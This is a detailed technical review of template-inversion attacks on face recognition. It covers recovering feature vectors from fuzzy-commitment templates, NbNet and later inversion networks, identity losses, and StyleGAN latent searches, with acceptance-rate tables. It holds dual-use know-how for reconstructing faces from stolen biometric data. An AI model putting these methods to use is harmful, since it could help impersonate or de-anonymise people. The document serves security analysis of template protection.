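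The researchers don't report how far above the threshold the vectors were. They also don't say whether the people in the test photographs appeared in the training set, which could have made the test easier.

A recovered vector can also be far from the original and still pass a face system's threshold. At the strict FaceNet threshold of 0.51 that Mai and colleagues used, a vector 59 degrees away from the original matches. Newer extractors can separate people at lower values. At the same FAR, *Breaking Template Protection* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2024) gives thresholds of 0.24 for ArcFace and 0.29 for ElasticFace, which allow errors of 76 and 73 degrees. The general figure of 0.8 for one-bit compression is well above all three thresholds. Keller and colleagues may have used a different threshold, but a perfect score at a threshold like these would allow a sizeable error in every recovered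 vector.

Such errors matter when the thief tries the result somewhere else. Suppose the similarity to the employee's enrolled vector is 0.8 for the recovered vector and 0.6 for another photograph of her. Both match at a threshold of 0.51. But if the two errors are unrelated, the similarity between the recovered vector and the other photograph will be about 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the system will reject the recovered vector.

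Feng and Yuen built face images from binary templates. A face recognition system accepted these images in 100% of cases on one database and 77.14% on another, but Feng and Yuen warned that the images might not look like the person.

The error in the recovered vector carries through to the finished image. When Keller and colleagues tested images against a different photograph of the victim at a FAR of 0.1%, those made from recovered vectors passed 41% of the time, compared with 65% for those made from the true vectors. The same network made both sets of images, so the difference comes from step two. The recovered vectors can still be useful without being exact. In the 2021 journal version, Keller and colleagues write that these vectors also pass the threshold when compared with vectors from other photographs of the same person.

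A closer estimate of the feature vector can remove most of the loss. Paik, Kim and Seo made face images from the vectors they recovered and compared them with other photographs of the same people. The images' acceptance rates were only about 0.3% to 1.4% below those of the ordinary recognition system. For earlier attacks on the same kind of scheme, which recovered vectors further from the originals, the gap was about 20% to 84%.

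### Changing W or keeping it secret

G learns to invert one particular W, so if every user has a different W, the attacker must train a new pair of networks for each victim. Keller and colleagues argue that this takes more time but does not lower the success rate. They did not test this, because they used the same W for everyone, but the argument is convincing. Random tables are much alike, so there is no reason why a user's own W should hide her vector better than a shared one.

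Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel provide some experimental support. They attacked BioHashing, a scheme that also projects a vector onto random directions and keeps the signs, in a setting where each user had a separate key that the attacker knew. They could still reconstruct faces, but had to train a new network for each stolen template. They suggest that attacks based on search could avoid this training. Until such attacks are developed, separate keys hinder someone who wants a million faces much more than someone who wants a particular person's face.

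Using different tables for the same person can help a thief who steals more than one of that person's templates. In the two-dimensional example, a second system with its lines turned by 45 degrees would cut the remaining quarter of the plane in half. *On the Risk of Cancelable Biometrics* reports that, for BioHashing with 500-bit templates, several stolen templates of one person allowed a better reconstruction than one. If an operator replaces W after a breach and is then breached again, the thief may gain a second set of planes that narrows down the same face.

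All of these attackers know W, and Keller and colleagues did not test any who don't. In theory, if the numbers in W are independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero, every vector is equally likely to produce any given template. An attacker without W would then learn nothing about the vector from a single template. The attacker also could not try strangers' faces offline, because turning them into bits requires W.

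A secret W has the same storage problem as an encryption key. Keller and colleagues expect that an attacker with a commercial product could find the binarisation by examining its code. A separate W for each user, stored on a token or in a secure chip, would be harder to steal in bulk. Researchers disagree about whether a scheme should depend on keeping W secret. Paik, Kim and Seo expect a protected template to be hard to invert even when its random values are public, while Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel conclude from their results that operators must take steps to keep the keys secret.

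Keeping W secret would also fail to stop an attacker who could feed chosen vectors into the live system. Rahimi and colleagues say that their attack on login results applies to any protection that keeps recognition accurate. The useful defences against that attacker are limiting login attempts and accepting input only from the system's own camera.

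## Step three: training a network to turn a feature vector into a face

The thief now has an estimate of the victim's feature vector and wants to turn it into a picture. In the FaceNet system the vector is 128 numbers, while even a small colour picture, 160 pixels on each side, is 76,800. The extractor has discarded most of the information in the photograph, so no method can recover the photograph exactly from the vector. But any picture of the same person may be enough for the thief, and the extractor is trained to keep the information that identifies a person.

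### Why a vector can be inverted

Any one vector can come from a vast number of pictures. Zhmoginov and Sandler (2016) point out in *Inverting face embeddings with convolutional neural networks* that pictures of one person in different poses should in theory all give the same vector. Most of the other pictures that give it look like scattered fragments of faces or random noise. An inversion method therefore needs some information about what faces look like in order to produce one.

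An inversion network learns to turn feature vectors into face images from pairs of public photographs and their vectors, which nobody has to label by hand. Similar faces have similar vectors, so the network can also reconstruct the face of a victim whose photographs were not in the training data.

Razzhigaev, Kireev and colleagues (2020) found that turning a photograph grey barely changes its vector in most cases, and concluded that nobody can properly recover the colours from the vector. A network that produces a colour picture therefore has to fill them in from faces with similar vectors.

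Face vectors also keep other details that the extractor should have dropped. In *Deep Face Decoder*, Križaj, Plesh and colleagues (2024) cite earlier studies that used face vectors to predict facts unrelated to identity. Križaj and colleagues built an inversion network to see what two extractors keep, and found that the newer one discarded more information about the face's pose, scale and position. When they combined the vectors of several photographs of one person, the reconstruction showed a well-lit, front-facing face with a neutral expression. A system that stores the average vector of several photographs may therefore give a thief a cleaner portrait than a system that stores the vector of a single photograph.

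### From match scores to a trained network

The idea is older than deep face recognition. In 2007, Mohanty, Sarkar and Kasturi reconstructed faces without a template, using only the scores that a system returned when it compared pictures. As their slides, *Face Template Reconstruction from Match Scores*, describe, they had the system compare up to 600 strangers' faces with each other, and found a transformation of the images that reproduced the scores as distances. They then had the system compare the strangers with the unknown target, and used those scores to work out the target's position among them, much as distances to several masts locate a phone. Reversing the transformation turned that position into a picture of the target.

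Mohanty and colleagues report that, at a false accept rate of 1%, a commercial system accepted the reconstructed pictures 94% of the time on one collection of faces and 82% on another. Mai and colleagues give 73% in their summary of the 2007 journal article. Rounding the scores to two digits did not stop the attack, but rounding them to one digit cut its success from about 90% to 24%.

The transformation was linear, which Mai and colleagues say limited what it could represent. A deep extractor is far from linear, and Zhmoginov and Sandler used the extractor itself to guide the reconstruction. Their first method starts with noise, or with a "guiding" picture of another face, and gradually changes the pixels so that the picture's FaceNet vector gets closer to the target. This alone produced distorted pictures, so they added penalties for roughness and for differing too much from the guiding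 picture.

Increasing the penalty for roughness moved the picture's vector further from the target but made the person easier to recognise, so a closer vector does not guarantee a better likeness. If the guiding picture showed someone of another sex or nationality, the result could look like that person with a few of the target's features.

This search takes hundreds or thousands of steps for each face, so Zhmoginov and Sandler trained a network to do it in one pass. In a test on 100 vectors, the pictures from their largest network averaged a similarity of 0.83 to their targets. Pairs of real photographs of the same person average about 0.6. The slow search got closer to the target vectors, but the network's pictures looked better.

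They concluded that a FaceNet vector contains enough information to reconstruct a recognisable face. But their evidence was mostly pictures of celebrities, and they did not measure how often a recognition system would accept the reconstructed faces. They also needed white-box access to FaceNet.

### NbNet: building the picture in stages

In 2017, Mai, Cao, Yuen and Jain supplied the missing measurements with NbNet (neighbourly de-convolutional neural network), which needs only black-box access.

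NbNet enlarges the vector into a picture in six stages, which the paper calls de-convolution blocks. The first block turns the vector's 128 numbers into 512 grids, called channels, each 5 by 5. Each channel can represent a different aspect of the face. Each later block doubles the width and height of the channels, until they are 160 by 160. The number of channels falls as they grow, to 16, and a last step combines these into the red, green and blue of the finished picture.

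In an ordinary network of this type, each block computes all its channels directly from those of the previous block. Mai and colleagues found that many of the resulting channels were noisy or nearly identical and lacked detail. Adding more channels helped little, because the network treated them all alike.

NbNet computes only half of a block's channels by enlarging the previous block's channels. It computes the rest in groups of eight from channels that already exist in the same block. In the fifth block, which has 32 channels, it makes 16 by enlargement, derives eight more from those, and then derives the last eight. The network has two versions. In NbNet-A, each group uses only the group just before it, while in NbNet-B, each group uses all the earlier channels in the block. In both versions, the later groups can add detail to neighbouring channels instead of repeating them. Both are also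 smaller than the ordinary network, which has 4.4 million adjustable numbers. NbNet-A has 2.3 million and NbNet-B has 3.4 million.

Once trained, NbNet-B takes about half a millisecond per face on a graphics card, so a thief with a million stolen vectors could process them all in about eight minutes.

### Learning from faces that do not exist

The training photographs need to show many different people, because photographs of the same person have similar vectors. Mai and colleagues had 1.9 million usable photographs from VGG-Face, but these showed only 2,622 people.

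The researchers therefore used the photographs to train a face generator called DCGAN. It has two competing networks, one that produces faces from random numbers and one that learns to distinguish those faces from real photographs. The researchers ran the generated faces through FaceNet to get their vectors, then trained NbNet on about 19 million pairs of faces and vectors. The faces don't need to belong to real people, because FaceNet computes a vector for any face.

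With everything else the same, this raised NbNet-B's success in the same-image test from 73% to 90%. Adding real photographs from two other collections did not help, perhaps because they still showed too few different people.

### Comparing pixels or comparing features

Mai and colleagues tried two losses for comparing each reconstruction x′ with the original photograph x. The pixel loss is the average difference between corresponding pixel values:

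pixel loss = (|x₁ − x′₁| + |x₂ − x′₂| + … + |xₘ − x′ₘ|) ÷ m

This loss also penalises the network for details that the vector doesn't contain. Suppose two training photographs have the same vector, but the wall behind the face is black (0) in one and white (255) in the other. Whatever shade of grey the network outputs for the wall, its average error over the two is 127.5. The network cannot reduce this error, and training on it teaches the network nothing about the face.

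The perceptual loss first passes both pictures through VGG-19, a network trained to recognise objects, and compares the outputs of one of its middle layers:

perceptual loss = ½ × ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖²

Here F is the output of that layer, and the double bars stand for the length of the difference. Layers like this respond to edges, textures and shapes more than to exact pixel values, so a reconstruction can score well if its features are right, even if the lighting is slightly off. Mai and colleagues first trained the network with the pixel loss, then refined it with the perceptual loss.

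The table gives their results on LFW with FaceNet at a FAR of 0.1%. The older regression method dates from 2013, before deep templates were common.

| Method | Same image | Different image |
|---|---|---|
| Older regression method | 19.76% | 4.41% |
| Ordinary network, generated faces, pixel loss | 70.22% | 26.22% |
| NbNet-B, real faces, pixel loss | 72.53% | 27.38% |
| NbNet-B, generated faces, pixel loss | 89.52% | 37.09% |
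| Ordinary network, generated faces, perceptual loss | 84.65% | 45.63% |
| NbNet-A, generated faces, perceptual loss | **95.20%** | 53.91% |
| NbNet-B, generated faces, perceptual loss | 94.37% | **58.05%** |
| Real photographs | 100% | 97.33% |

In the different-image test, the perceptual loss helped more than the new blocks did. The ordinary network with the perceptual loss scored 46%, compared with 37% for NbNet-B with the pixel loss. These figures are slightly conservative because each is the average of ten trials minus one standard deviation.

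### Why success falls from 95% to 58%

The 95.20% and 58.05% figures come from different versions of NbNet, but each version's rate falls by about 40 percentage points when the system has enrolled a different photograph of the same person. The rate for real photographs falls by less than three points, so the difficulty of matching two photographs of one person explains little of the drop on its own.

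Most of it comes from two errors adding up, as with the recovered vectors in step two. The reconstruction differs somewhat from the photograph that produced the stolen vector, and that photograph differs from the one the system enrolled.

Results at a looser threshold support this explanation. At a FAR of 1%, where the threshold drops from 0.51 to 0.38, NbNet-B's reconstructions pass 98.63% of same-image tests and 87.37% of different-image tests. In roughly three out of ten comparisons with a second photograph, the reconstruction was similar enough to pass the looser threshold but not the stricter one. Those reconstructions could still help someone trying to identify the victim.

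Mai and colleagues also reconstructed faces from one set of photographs in the FERET collection and searched for each among 994 photographs of enrolled people. The best match was the right person 92.84% of the time, even though the enrolled photograph was different from the one used for the reconstruction. With real photographs, the rate was 98.89%.

The choice of training faces also mattered. On FRGC, a set of frontal photographs where the threshold was much higher, at 0.80, a network trained on VGG-Face's web photographs passed only 6% of different-image tests at a FAR of 0.1%, while one trained on Multi-PIE's controlled frontal portraits passed 38%. On LFW, whose photographs come from the web, the network trained on VGG-Face did better, so an attacker benefits from knowing what kind of photograph the system uses.

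### The identity loss

NbNet did much worse against ArcFace, a newer extractor. Razzhigaev and colleagues retrained NbNet on 5.8 million real photographs. On 100 faces from LFW, the average similarity between the reconstruction and the target was only 0.25, close to the threshold of 0.24 for a FAR of 0.1%. The reconstructions looked good whether or not they matched the target, so their appearance was not evidence of a match.

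Razzhigaev and colleagues blamed the pixel loss, which depends heavily on skin tone and very little on the eyebrows or the shape of the nose. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also used the perceptual loss, as Mai and colleagues had. Neither loss measures whether the extractor would recognise the person.

An identity loss measures this. It passes the original and the reconstruction through an extractor E and compares the two feature vectors. Otroshi Shahreza (2024), in *On the Information in Deep Biometric Templates*, defines it as

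identity loss = ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖₁ − cosine similarity of E(x′) and E(x)

The first part adds up the differences between corresponding numbers in the two vectors. The loss falls as those differences shrink and as the vectors get closer in direction. The identity loss depends only on the vectors, so it can be small even when the background is wrong, and a picture that looks right still has a large loss if its vector belongs to someone else.

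Training with this loss requires white-box access to E, because the attacker has to calculate how changing each pixel would change the vector. Mai and colleagues, who assumed black-box access, trained without this loss.

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2023), in *Blackbox Face Reconstruction from Deep Facial Embeddings*, avoided the problem by computing the identity loss with a second extractor whose internal workings the attacker knows. The target extractor still supplies the inversion network's input vectors. This method works if both extractors respond to the same facial features. According to Otroshi Shahreza, other researchers have instead trained a copy of the target extractor to imitate its outputs.

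### Results on newer extractors

In *Face Reconstruction from Deep Facial Embeddings using a Convolutional Neural Network* (2022), Otroshi Shahreza, Krivokuca and Marcel trained an inversion network with several combined losses and tested it on ArcFace and another newer extractor, ElasticFace. The same three researchers extended the work to cover 31 extractors in *Vulnerability of State-of-the-Art Face Recognition Models to Template Inversion Attack* (2024). Otroshi Shahreza's thesis describes the later network in detail.

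The network's blocks enlarge the channels and then correct them three times. Each correction adds to the previous result instead of replacing it, which preserves detail from earlier steps. Training combines the pixel, perceptual and identity losses with a fourth loss that compares the structure of the two pictures.

The thesis compares this network with the earlier ones on ArcFace, at a FAR of 0.1%. MOBIO contains pictures taken with phones and laptops, and AgeDB contains pictures of famous people taken many years apart.

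| Method | Access | MOBIO | LFW | AgeDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NbNet-B, retrained | Black-box | 21.90% | 39.49% | 5.18% |
| Zhmoginov and Sandler's, retrained | White-box | 85.71% | 85.87% | 54.18% |
| Newer network, ElasticFace for the identity loss | Black-box | 97.14% | 91.08% | 70.38% |
| Newer network, ArcFace for the identity loss | White-box | 100% | 96.48% | 84.60% |

On LFW, an attacker without white-box access loses only about five percentage points. Keeping an extractor's internals secret therefore gives weak protection if the attacker can still run pictures through it.

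All of these are same-image tests, so the 96.48% should be compared with NbNet's 95.20% on FaceNet, not its 58.05%. The thesis also found that reconstructions are sometimes accepted more often than genuine photographs. With MobileFaceNet, a small extractor, the system accepted 67% of reconstructions on LFW but only 53% of genuine second photographs, because the reconstructions only had to match the photographs they came from.

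NbNet's 39.49% may slightly understate how well it works. Otroshi Shahreza trained every method on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 photographs, whereas the original NbNet was trained on some 19 million generated faces. But Razzhigaev and colleagues also got poor results with millions of photographs, so a shortage of training faces probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

The new loss seems to matter more than the new blocks. When Otroshi Shahreza trained the ordinary network and both versions of NbNet with the full combination of losses, all three performed about as well as the new design, which has roughly three times as many parameters as NbNet-B. The new blocks had a clear advantage only without the identity loss. Increasing the training set from 70,000 photographs to 494,414 raised the attack's success rate on LFW only slightly, from 96.48% to 97.03%.

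Otroshi Shahreza compared 17 extractors with different internal designs and found that the more accurate ones were generally more vulnerable to reconstruction, with success rates on LFW ranging from 53% to 90%. This makes sense, because an extractor that captures a person's identity more reliably also gives the inversion network more information. The pattern has exceptions. On AgeDB, the extractor AdaFace recognised more genuine photographs than ElasticFace (95% against 92%) but accepted far fewer reconstructions (68% against 87%).

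### Pictures that satisfy only one extractor

A network trained with an identity loss could learn to exploit quirks of the extractor instead of producing a better likeness. Razzhigaev and colleagues saw something similar with their search method, which repeatedly kept whichever change best matched the target vector in ArcFace. Its pictures averaged a similarity of 0.90 with ArcFace, but only 0.45 with FaceNet, which the search had not used. NbNet's pictures scored 0.34 with FaceNet, so the search still produced a better likeness, but by much less than ArcFace's scores suggested.

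The problem can be far worse with fingerprints. Wijewardena, Grosz and colleagues (2022), in *Fingerprint Template Invertibility*, reconstructed fingerprints from the vectors of a network called DeepPrint. At a false accept rate of 0.01%, DeepPrint accepted 86% of the reconstructions in the same-image test, while a commercial fingerprint matcher accepted fewer than 1%.

The black-box results suggest that face reconstructions depend less on such quirks. The identity loss in those tests used ElasticFace, yet ArcFace accepted 91% of the reconstructed pictures on LFW. The check is not fully independent, because the inversion network was trained on ArcFace's vectors and both extractors were trained on the same photo collection.

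Križaj and colleagues used no identity loss because they wanted to see what a vector contains rather than get past a recognition system. They compared pixels, edges and perceptual features, once over the whole picture and once over the central part of the face. They argue that methods built for attack optimize only the distance between vectors, so they don't necessarily produce the closest visual match.

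The networks here with published output sizes all produce small images, between 112 and 224 pixels on each side. That is enough for an extractor, but later methods produce more realistic faces by using pre-trained generators such as StyleGAN, or diffusion models, as in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026).

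## How well the three-step attack worked

For step three, Keller and colleagues used a copy of NbNet that its makers had trained on FaceNet vectors. It produced a face image for each of the 289 accounts, out of 300, that they had opened by guessing in step one. The four tests compared each image with either the enrolled photograph or a second photograph of the same person, using either FaceNet or a different extractor (LightCNN or Dlib).

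The researchers also gave NbNet the true feature vectors of the same people, as if the thief had stolen unprotected templates. Any difference between the two sets of images comes from step two.

### Results of the four tests

The table gives acceptance rates at a FAR of 0.1% for systems that compare feature vectors. The last column covers the whole attack, including the 11 accounts that guessing failed to open, which count as failures. The two columns before it exclude those accounts.

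| Test | Real photograph | Image from the true vector | Image from the recovered vector | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same image, FaceNet | 100% | 95.16% | **83.39%** | 80.36% |
| Different image, FaceNet | 97.34% | 65.05% | **41.18%** | 39.68% |
| Same image, LightCNN | 100% | 72.66% | **39.79%** | 38.35% |
| Same image, Dlib | 100% | 78.89% | **55.71%** | 53.68% |
| Different image, LightCNN | 95.66% | 38.75% | **20.76%** | 20.01% |
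| Different image, Dlib | 92.23% | 49.83% | **26.30%** | 25.35% |

Even with a new photograph and a new extractor, the whole attack succeeded at least 200 times as often as a random stranger's photograph would.

These rates are based on small numbers of people. The 83.39% is 241 out of 289, and the 20.76% is 60 out of 289. Chance could move most of the rates by about five percentage points either way, which may explain the gap between LightCNN and Dlib in the last two rows. The fall from 83% to 41% when the photograph changes is far too large to be due to chance.

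The 41.18% measures how good the images are once the thief has the binary template. The 39.68% is closer to the share of accounts in a stolen database that would yield a usable face. The two figures are nearly the same for FaceNet because guessing opened 96.3% of accounts. The gap would be wider for a system built on Dlib, where guessing opened only 75%, but Keller and colleagues did not reconstruct images for that system.

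Raising the FAR to 1% lets strangers pass ten times as often. At that setting, the images from recovered vectors passed 96.19% of the time against the enrolled photograph and 76.12% against a second photograph. When both the photograph and the extractor were changed, LightCNN accepted 46.37% of the images and Dlib accepted 64.71%.

People who cite the 2020 paper tend to take its figures from the abstract, where Keller and colleagues give "more than 78%" for the simplest scenario. None of their results for protected templates match that figure. The closest one in their tables is 78.34%, for images made from unprotected vectors, so they may have taken it from the wrong row. The abstract of the 2021 journal version gives "more than 83%". For the hardest tests, the 2020 abstract gives acceptance rates of 50 to 120 times the FAR, and the 2021 abstract gives 170 to 210 times. The 2020 range is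 for systems that compare bits, which have lower acceptance rates than those in the table above.

### Where the attack loses faces

NbNet and step two both reduce the attack's success more as the tests get harder. In the test with a different photograph and LightCNN, a second real photograph would get about 276 of the 289 people accepted. NbNet's images got 112 accepted when made from the true vectors and 60 when made from the recovered vectors. Step one had already lost the attacker 11 of 300 accounts, a small loss by comparison.

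In the easiest test, NbNet's images from true vectors did almost as well as the photographs themselves. When only the photograph changed, they passed about two-thirds as often as a real second photograph. When the extractor changed too, they passed 54% as often with Dlib and 41% as often with LightCNN.

Step two follows a similar pattern, removing about one in eight successes in the easiest test and nearly half in the two hardest, where the error in the recovered vector adds to the errors from the image and the second photograph.

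When given true vectors, the image step, NbNet, worked about as well for Keller and colleagues as it had for its inventors, Mai and colleagues. Keller and colleagues got 95% for the same image and 65% for a different one. Mai and colleagues had reported about 95% and 58% on the same photo collection and at the same FAR. They subtracted a standard deviation from their averages, which would account for some of the difference.

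NbNet also limits what the attack could achieve. Keller and colleagues chose it for convenience and note that another reconstruction method could replace it. The 38.75% for true vectors in the LightCNN test reflects what a 2017 network could do, and a FaceNet vector may well contain enough information for a better image.

The same table shows roughly how much fuzzy commitment protected its users. A thief with unprotected vectors can skip the guessing, so the protection's effect is the difference between the success rate of images made from the true vectors and that of the whole attack. Fuzzy commitment reduced the thief's success rate from 95% to 80% in the easiest test and from 39% to 20% in the hardest. Across all six rows, it prevented between a sixth and a half of the successful attacks. It also causes the system to reject more genuine users, because the scheme has to compare bits.

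### When the protected template gave the better image

Everything so far concerns systems that compare feature vectors. A system with fuzzy commitment compares bits, so Keller and colleagues repeated the tests with binary templates. They binarised the vectors in the second system by the same method as in the first.

| Test, comparing bits at a FAR of 0.1% | Real photograph | Image from the true vector | Image from the recovered vector |
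|---|---|---|---|
| Same image, FaceNet | 100% | 81.31% | **87.89%** |
| Different image, FaceNet | 85.94% | 46.02% | 36.68% |
| Same image, LightCNN | 100% | 43.60% | 21.80% |
| Same image, Dlib | 100% | 22.84% | 13.15% |
| Different image, LightCNN | 84.08% | 20.42% | 12.46% |
| Different image, Dlib | 20.21% | 11.07% | 5.19% |

In the first row, the thief does better with the protected template than with the unprotected one. Images made from the recovered vectors were accepted for 254 people, 19 more than images made from the true vectors, even though the recovered vectors are only estimates.

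Keller and colleagues attribute this to what each image was made from. The attack started from the bits, so converting its image's vector back to bits brings it closer to the starting point, whereas the other images started from the exact vector, and converting them to bits moves them away from it.

For example, in the toy system from step one, the employee's stored vector (1, 2, 2) has dot products of 1, −2 and 5 with the columns of W, which gives the template 101. The first dot product is close to zero, so a small error can flip the first bit. Suppose step two estimates the vector as (1, 1, 3). This estimate also gives the template 101, but its dot products are 3, −6 and 4, all well away from zero.

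Now suppose that NbNet makes the same mistake with both vectors, lowering the first number by 1 and raising the second by 1:

| | From the true vector | From the recovered vector |
|---|---|---|
| Vector given to NbNet | (1, 2, 2) | (1, 1, 3) |
| Vector of the finished image | (0, 3, 2) | (0, 2, 3) |
| Its dot products | −1, −3, 8 | 1, −7, 7 |
| Its template | 001 | **101** |
| Cosine similarity to the stored vector | 0.92 | 0.92 |

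The two images are equally good matches in a system that compares vectors, but a system that compares bits finds one wrong bit in the first image and none in the second.

Real recovered vectors probably behave like this, because the network in step two learns to return roughly the average of the vectors that share a template, and an average tends to lie away from the edges of its region. Keller and colleagues did not measure this, but the other rows fit the explanation. A second photograph has its own template, and a different extractor has a different set of planes, so lying well inside the first photograph's region is no advantage. In all five of those tests, the true vectors gave better images.

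Dlib's 5.19% in the last row is weak evidence that it resists the attack, because the system also rejects most genuine photographs. It accepts a reconstruction about a quarter as often as it accepts the real person.

### The Amazon Rekognition test

LightCNN and Dlib are free to download. To test a commercial product, Keller and colleagues built a mock login system on Amazon Rekognition, a face comparison service whose inner workings they knew nothing about. The system enrolled each person with one photograph and used Amazon's similarity score to decide whether a new image matched.

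Amazon's service accepted 64.8% of 1,000 reconstructed faces when it had enrolled the photograph the stolen template was made from, and 44.64% when it had enrolled a different photograph. Both rates are well above the corresponding averages for LightCNN and Dlib, even though the service accepted 99.1% of genuine pairs.

The threshold is the weak point because the researchers set it with only 1,000 pairs of different people. They lacked the resources to run the BLUFR benchmark's millions of comparisons on Amazon's service. With 1,000 pairs, a FAR of 0.1% corresponds to a single false match, which is statistically compatible with a true FAR anywhere from about 0.003% to 0.56%.

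If the true figure was near the top of that range, the Amazon test was several times more lenient than the others, which alone could explain the higher rates. At a FAR of 1%, LightCNN accepted 73% of the images against the same photograph and Dlib accepted 79%, both more than Amazon's service did. These results therefore don't show that Amazon's service was easier to fool.

The broader result still holds despite this problem. Even at a FAR of 0.56%, an acceptance rate of 44.64% would be about 80 times the rate for strangers, so the images contain some information about the victims that a system unknown to the attacker can detect.

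The second figure is also slightly puzzling, because 44.64% of 1,000 people would be 446.4 people. Only 1,680 of the 5,749 people in LFW have a second photograph, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about 290 of them. The different-image test may have covered only those people.

### How far the results can be trusted

All the image results for this attack come from one research group and would take some effort to repeat. In their survey of the field, *Biometric Template Protection for Neural-Network-based Face Recognition Systems* (2021), Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel found that Keller and colleagues had linked to the fuzzy commitment software they used, but not to code for the attack itself.

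Independent work by Prabhakar and colleagues in Singapore supports the general idea. They reconstructed faces from records under two other protection schemes, and FaceNet accepted more than 99% of the results for both. But they tested only against the same photograph, and at a threshold that let in 0.8% of strangers, so their rates are not comparable with the 83.39%.

The photographs are another limitation. Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel note that most of the pictures in LFW show celebrities doing things like speaking or playing sport. People logging in to a system look at the camera on purpose. It is hard to say which way this difference biases the results. Two login pictures of one person should resemble each other more than two press photographs, which would help a reconstruction made from one match the other. But an operator with such uniform pictures could set a much stricter threshold, and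 NbNet did badly under those conditions when its training photographs came from the web.

The attack also started from only one kind of stolen template, the kind FaceNet produces. In the image tests, the other extractors served only as second systems that the thief tried to enter. Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel point out that FaceNet's creators never released a public version, so researchers rely on other people's implementations. Keller and colleagues took theirs from a project called OpenFace.

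The extractors date from about 2015 to 2018, and FaceNet's vectors had 128 numbers, while many newer ones have 512. Two of the three researchers later worked with Rahimi and colleagues to run the same four tests on 300 LFW users with 512-number vectors. This time the attacker recovered the vectors almost perfectly through thousands of login attempts and used a newer method to make the images. When the images were tested against a different photograph with a different extractor, at a FAR of 0.1%, 55% of those made from ArcFace vectors passed in FaceNet, and 33.6% of those made from FaceNet vectors passed in ArcFace.

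Longer vectors from a newer extractor didn't stop reconstruction. But Rahimi and colleagues had no binarisation to undo, so their results give little indication of how much step two of the 2020 attack would lose on 512 bits from ArcFace. The age of the extractors matters most for that step.

Keller and colleagues compare their reconstructions only with random strangers, through the FAR, and not with the lookalikes found in step one. Each lookalike is a stranger whom FaceNet mistakes for the victim, so the stranger's photograph opens the breached account without any reconstruction. It might also do better than chance against the victim's second photograph, or in LightCNN, because the stranger may really look like the victim. Testing the lookalikes too would have shown how much steps two and three add. The reconstructions would probably do much better, since they come from the victim's exact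 template.

### Irreversibility and unlinkability

Despite these doubts, the attack shows that fuzzy commitment failed to make face templates irreversible. In *Reversing the Irreversible*, Gomez-Barrero and Galbally (2020) already called it an accepted fact that attackers could turn unprotected templates into matching samples, which template protection was supposed to prevent. Step one of the attack recovered the exact binary templates of 289 of the 300 people, which was enough to break the ISO/IEC standard's irreversibility requirement. The reconstructed images also show what a thief can do with the recovered templates outside the breached system.

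Keller and colleagues add that the images could reveal a victim's sex, age or ethnicity. That seems likely for many of the images, but the researchers did not test it.

The researchers' argument about unlinkability is less direct. A thief could reconstruct a face from one company's database and check whether it matches a record in another's. The evidence for this is the acceptance rate in the different-image tests, because the researchers did not try to match two whole databases. That rate is 21% to 26% at a FAR of 0.1% if the second company uses a different extractor and a different photograph.

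Such a link would be more useful if the second database were small. In a database of 1,000 people including the victim, the search would find the victim about a quarter of the time. It would also return one stranger on average, so only about one match in five would be correct. In a database of 100 people, about 70% of the matches would be correct. The standard does not exempt unreliable links, so fuzzy commitment fails the requirement whatever the database's size. The people in the databases are most at risk when the thief can narrow the search first, for example to the employees of one firm.

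## Reconstruction with pre-trained face generators

Many reconstruction methods published since NbNet start with a pre-trained generator, a network that already produces realistic faces, so the attacker does not have to train one from scratch. The attacker must still find a face that the generator can produce and whose feature vector matches the stolen one.

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on exact feature vectors, so the results do not include the errors that step two adds.

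### Latent codes

StyleGAN, the generator used in much of this research, turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a picture of a person who doesn't exist. Similar codes give similar faces. In StyleGAN3, the code has 512 numbers, while the picture, at 1,024 pixels on each side, has more than three million color values.

StyleGAN produces a sharp, plausible face from almost any latent code. A search over these codes is therefore limited almost entirely to faces and does not need the penalties that Zhmoginov and Sandler had to add to their pixel-by-pixel search.

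StyleGAN's mapping network turns the random numbers, z, into an intermediate code, w, and its synthesis network turns w into the picture. The early layers of the synthesis network set the pose and shape of the face, the middle layers set the eyes, nose and mouth, and the last layers set the fine texture and colour.

An attacker can search for either z or the intermediate code w. Any random z gives a face, but it is hard to control how changing z alters the picture. Changing w gives more control, but StyleGAN uses only some of the possible values of w, and the others may give pictures that don't look like faces.

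### Searching for the right code

One approach is to try codes until the generated face has nearly the right vector:

x* = argmin D(F(G(x)), t)

Here t is the stolen vector, x is a latent code, G is the generator and F is the feature extractor. D measures the distance between two vectors, and argmin means "the x that makes this distance smallest".

Vendrow and Vendrow (2021), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Deep Embeddings*, searched StyleGAN's codes by simulated annealing. This method makes random changes to a code and keeps those that bring the generated face's vector closer to the stolen one. Early in the search, it also accepts some changes that move the vector further away, so that it doesn't settle on the first roughly similar face. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2023), in *Face Reconstruction from Facial Templates by Learning Latent Space of a Generator*, report that Vendrow and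 Vendrow evaluated the method on only 20 images because each search took so much computation.

*Reconstruct Face from Features Using GAN Generator as a Distribution Constraint* (Dong, Miao and colleagues, 2022) uses a genetic algorithm, which works on many codes at once. In each round, the algorithm keeps the codes whose faces best match the stolen vector and combines them into new ones. With codes of three numbers, the parents (0.3, −1.2, 0.8) and (1.1, 0.4, −0.5) might produce (0.3, 0.4, −0.5), and a random change might then turn the 0.4 into 0.6. For one victim, the best similarity score rose from 0.35 to 0.63 over successive rounds.

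Dong and colleagues reconstructed the faces of 50 people from LFW. At a FAR of 0.1%, the system accepted 49 of the 50 reconstructions when it had enrolled the photograph that produced the stolen vector, but only 29.37% of attempts when it had enrolled a different photograph of the same person. NbNet reached 58% on the second test, but it attacked a different extractor, FaceNet, which accepted about 97% of genuine second photographs at this setting. The extractor that Dong and colleagues attacked accepted only 50.28%. Relative to real photographs, the two methods did about equally well.

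Changing the extractor lowered the acceptance rate more. Two other extractors matched 40% and 38% of the reconstructions to the original photograph, down from 98%, although both recognised about 98% of genuine pairs. Much of the match therefore seems to have depended on features specific to the extractor that guided the search. Razzhigaev and colleagues had seen the same problem when they searched without StyleGAN, so limiting the search to realistic faces does not remove it.

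### Learning a mapping from vector to code

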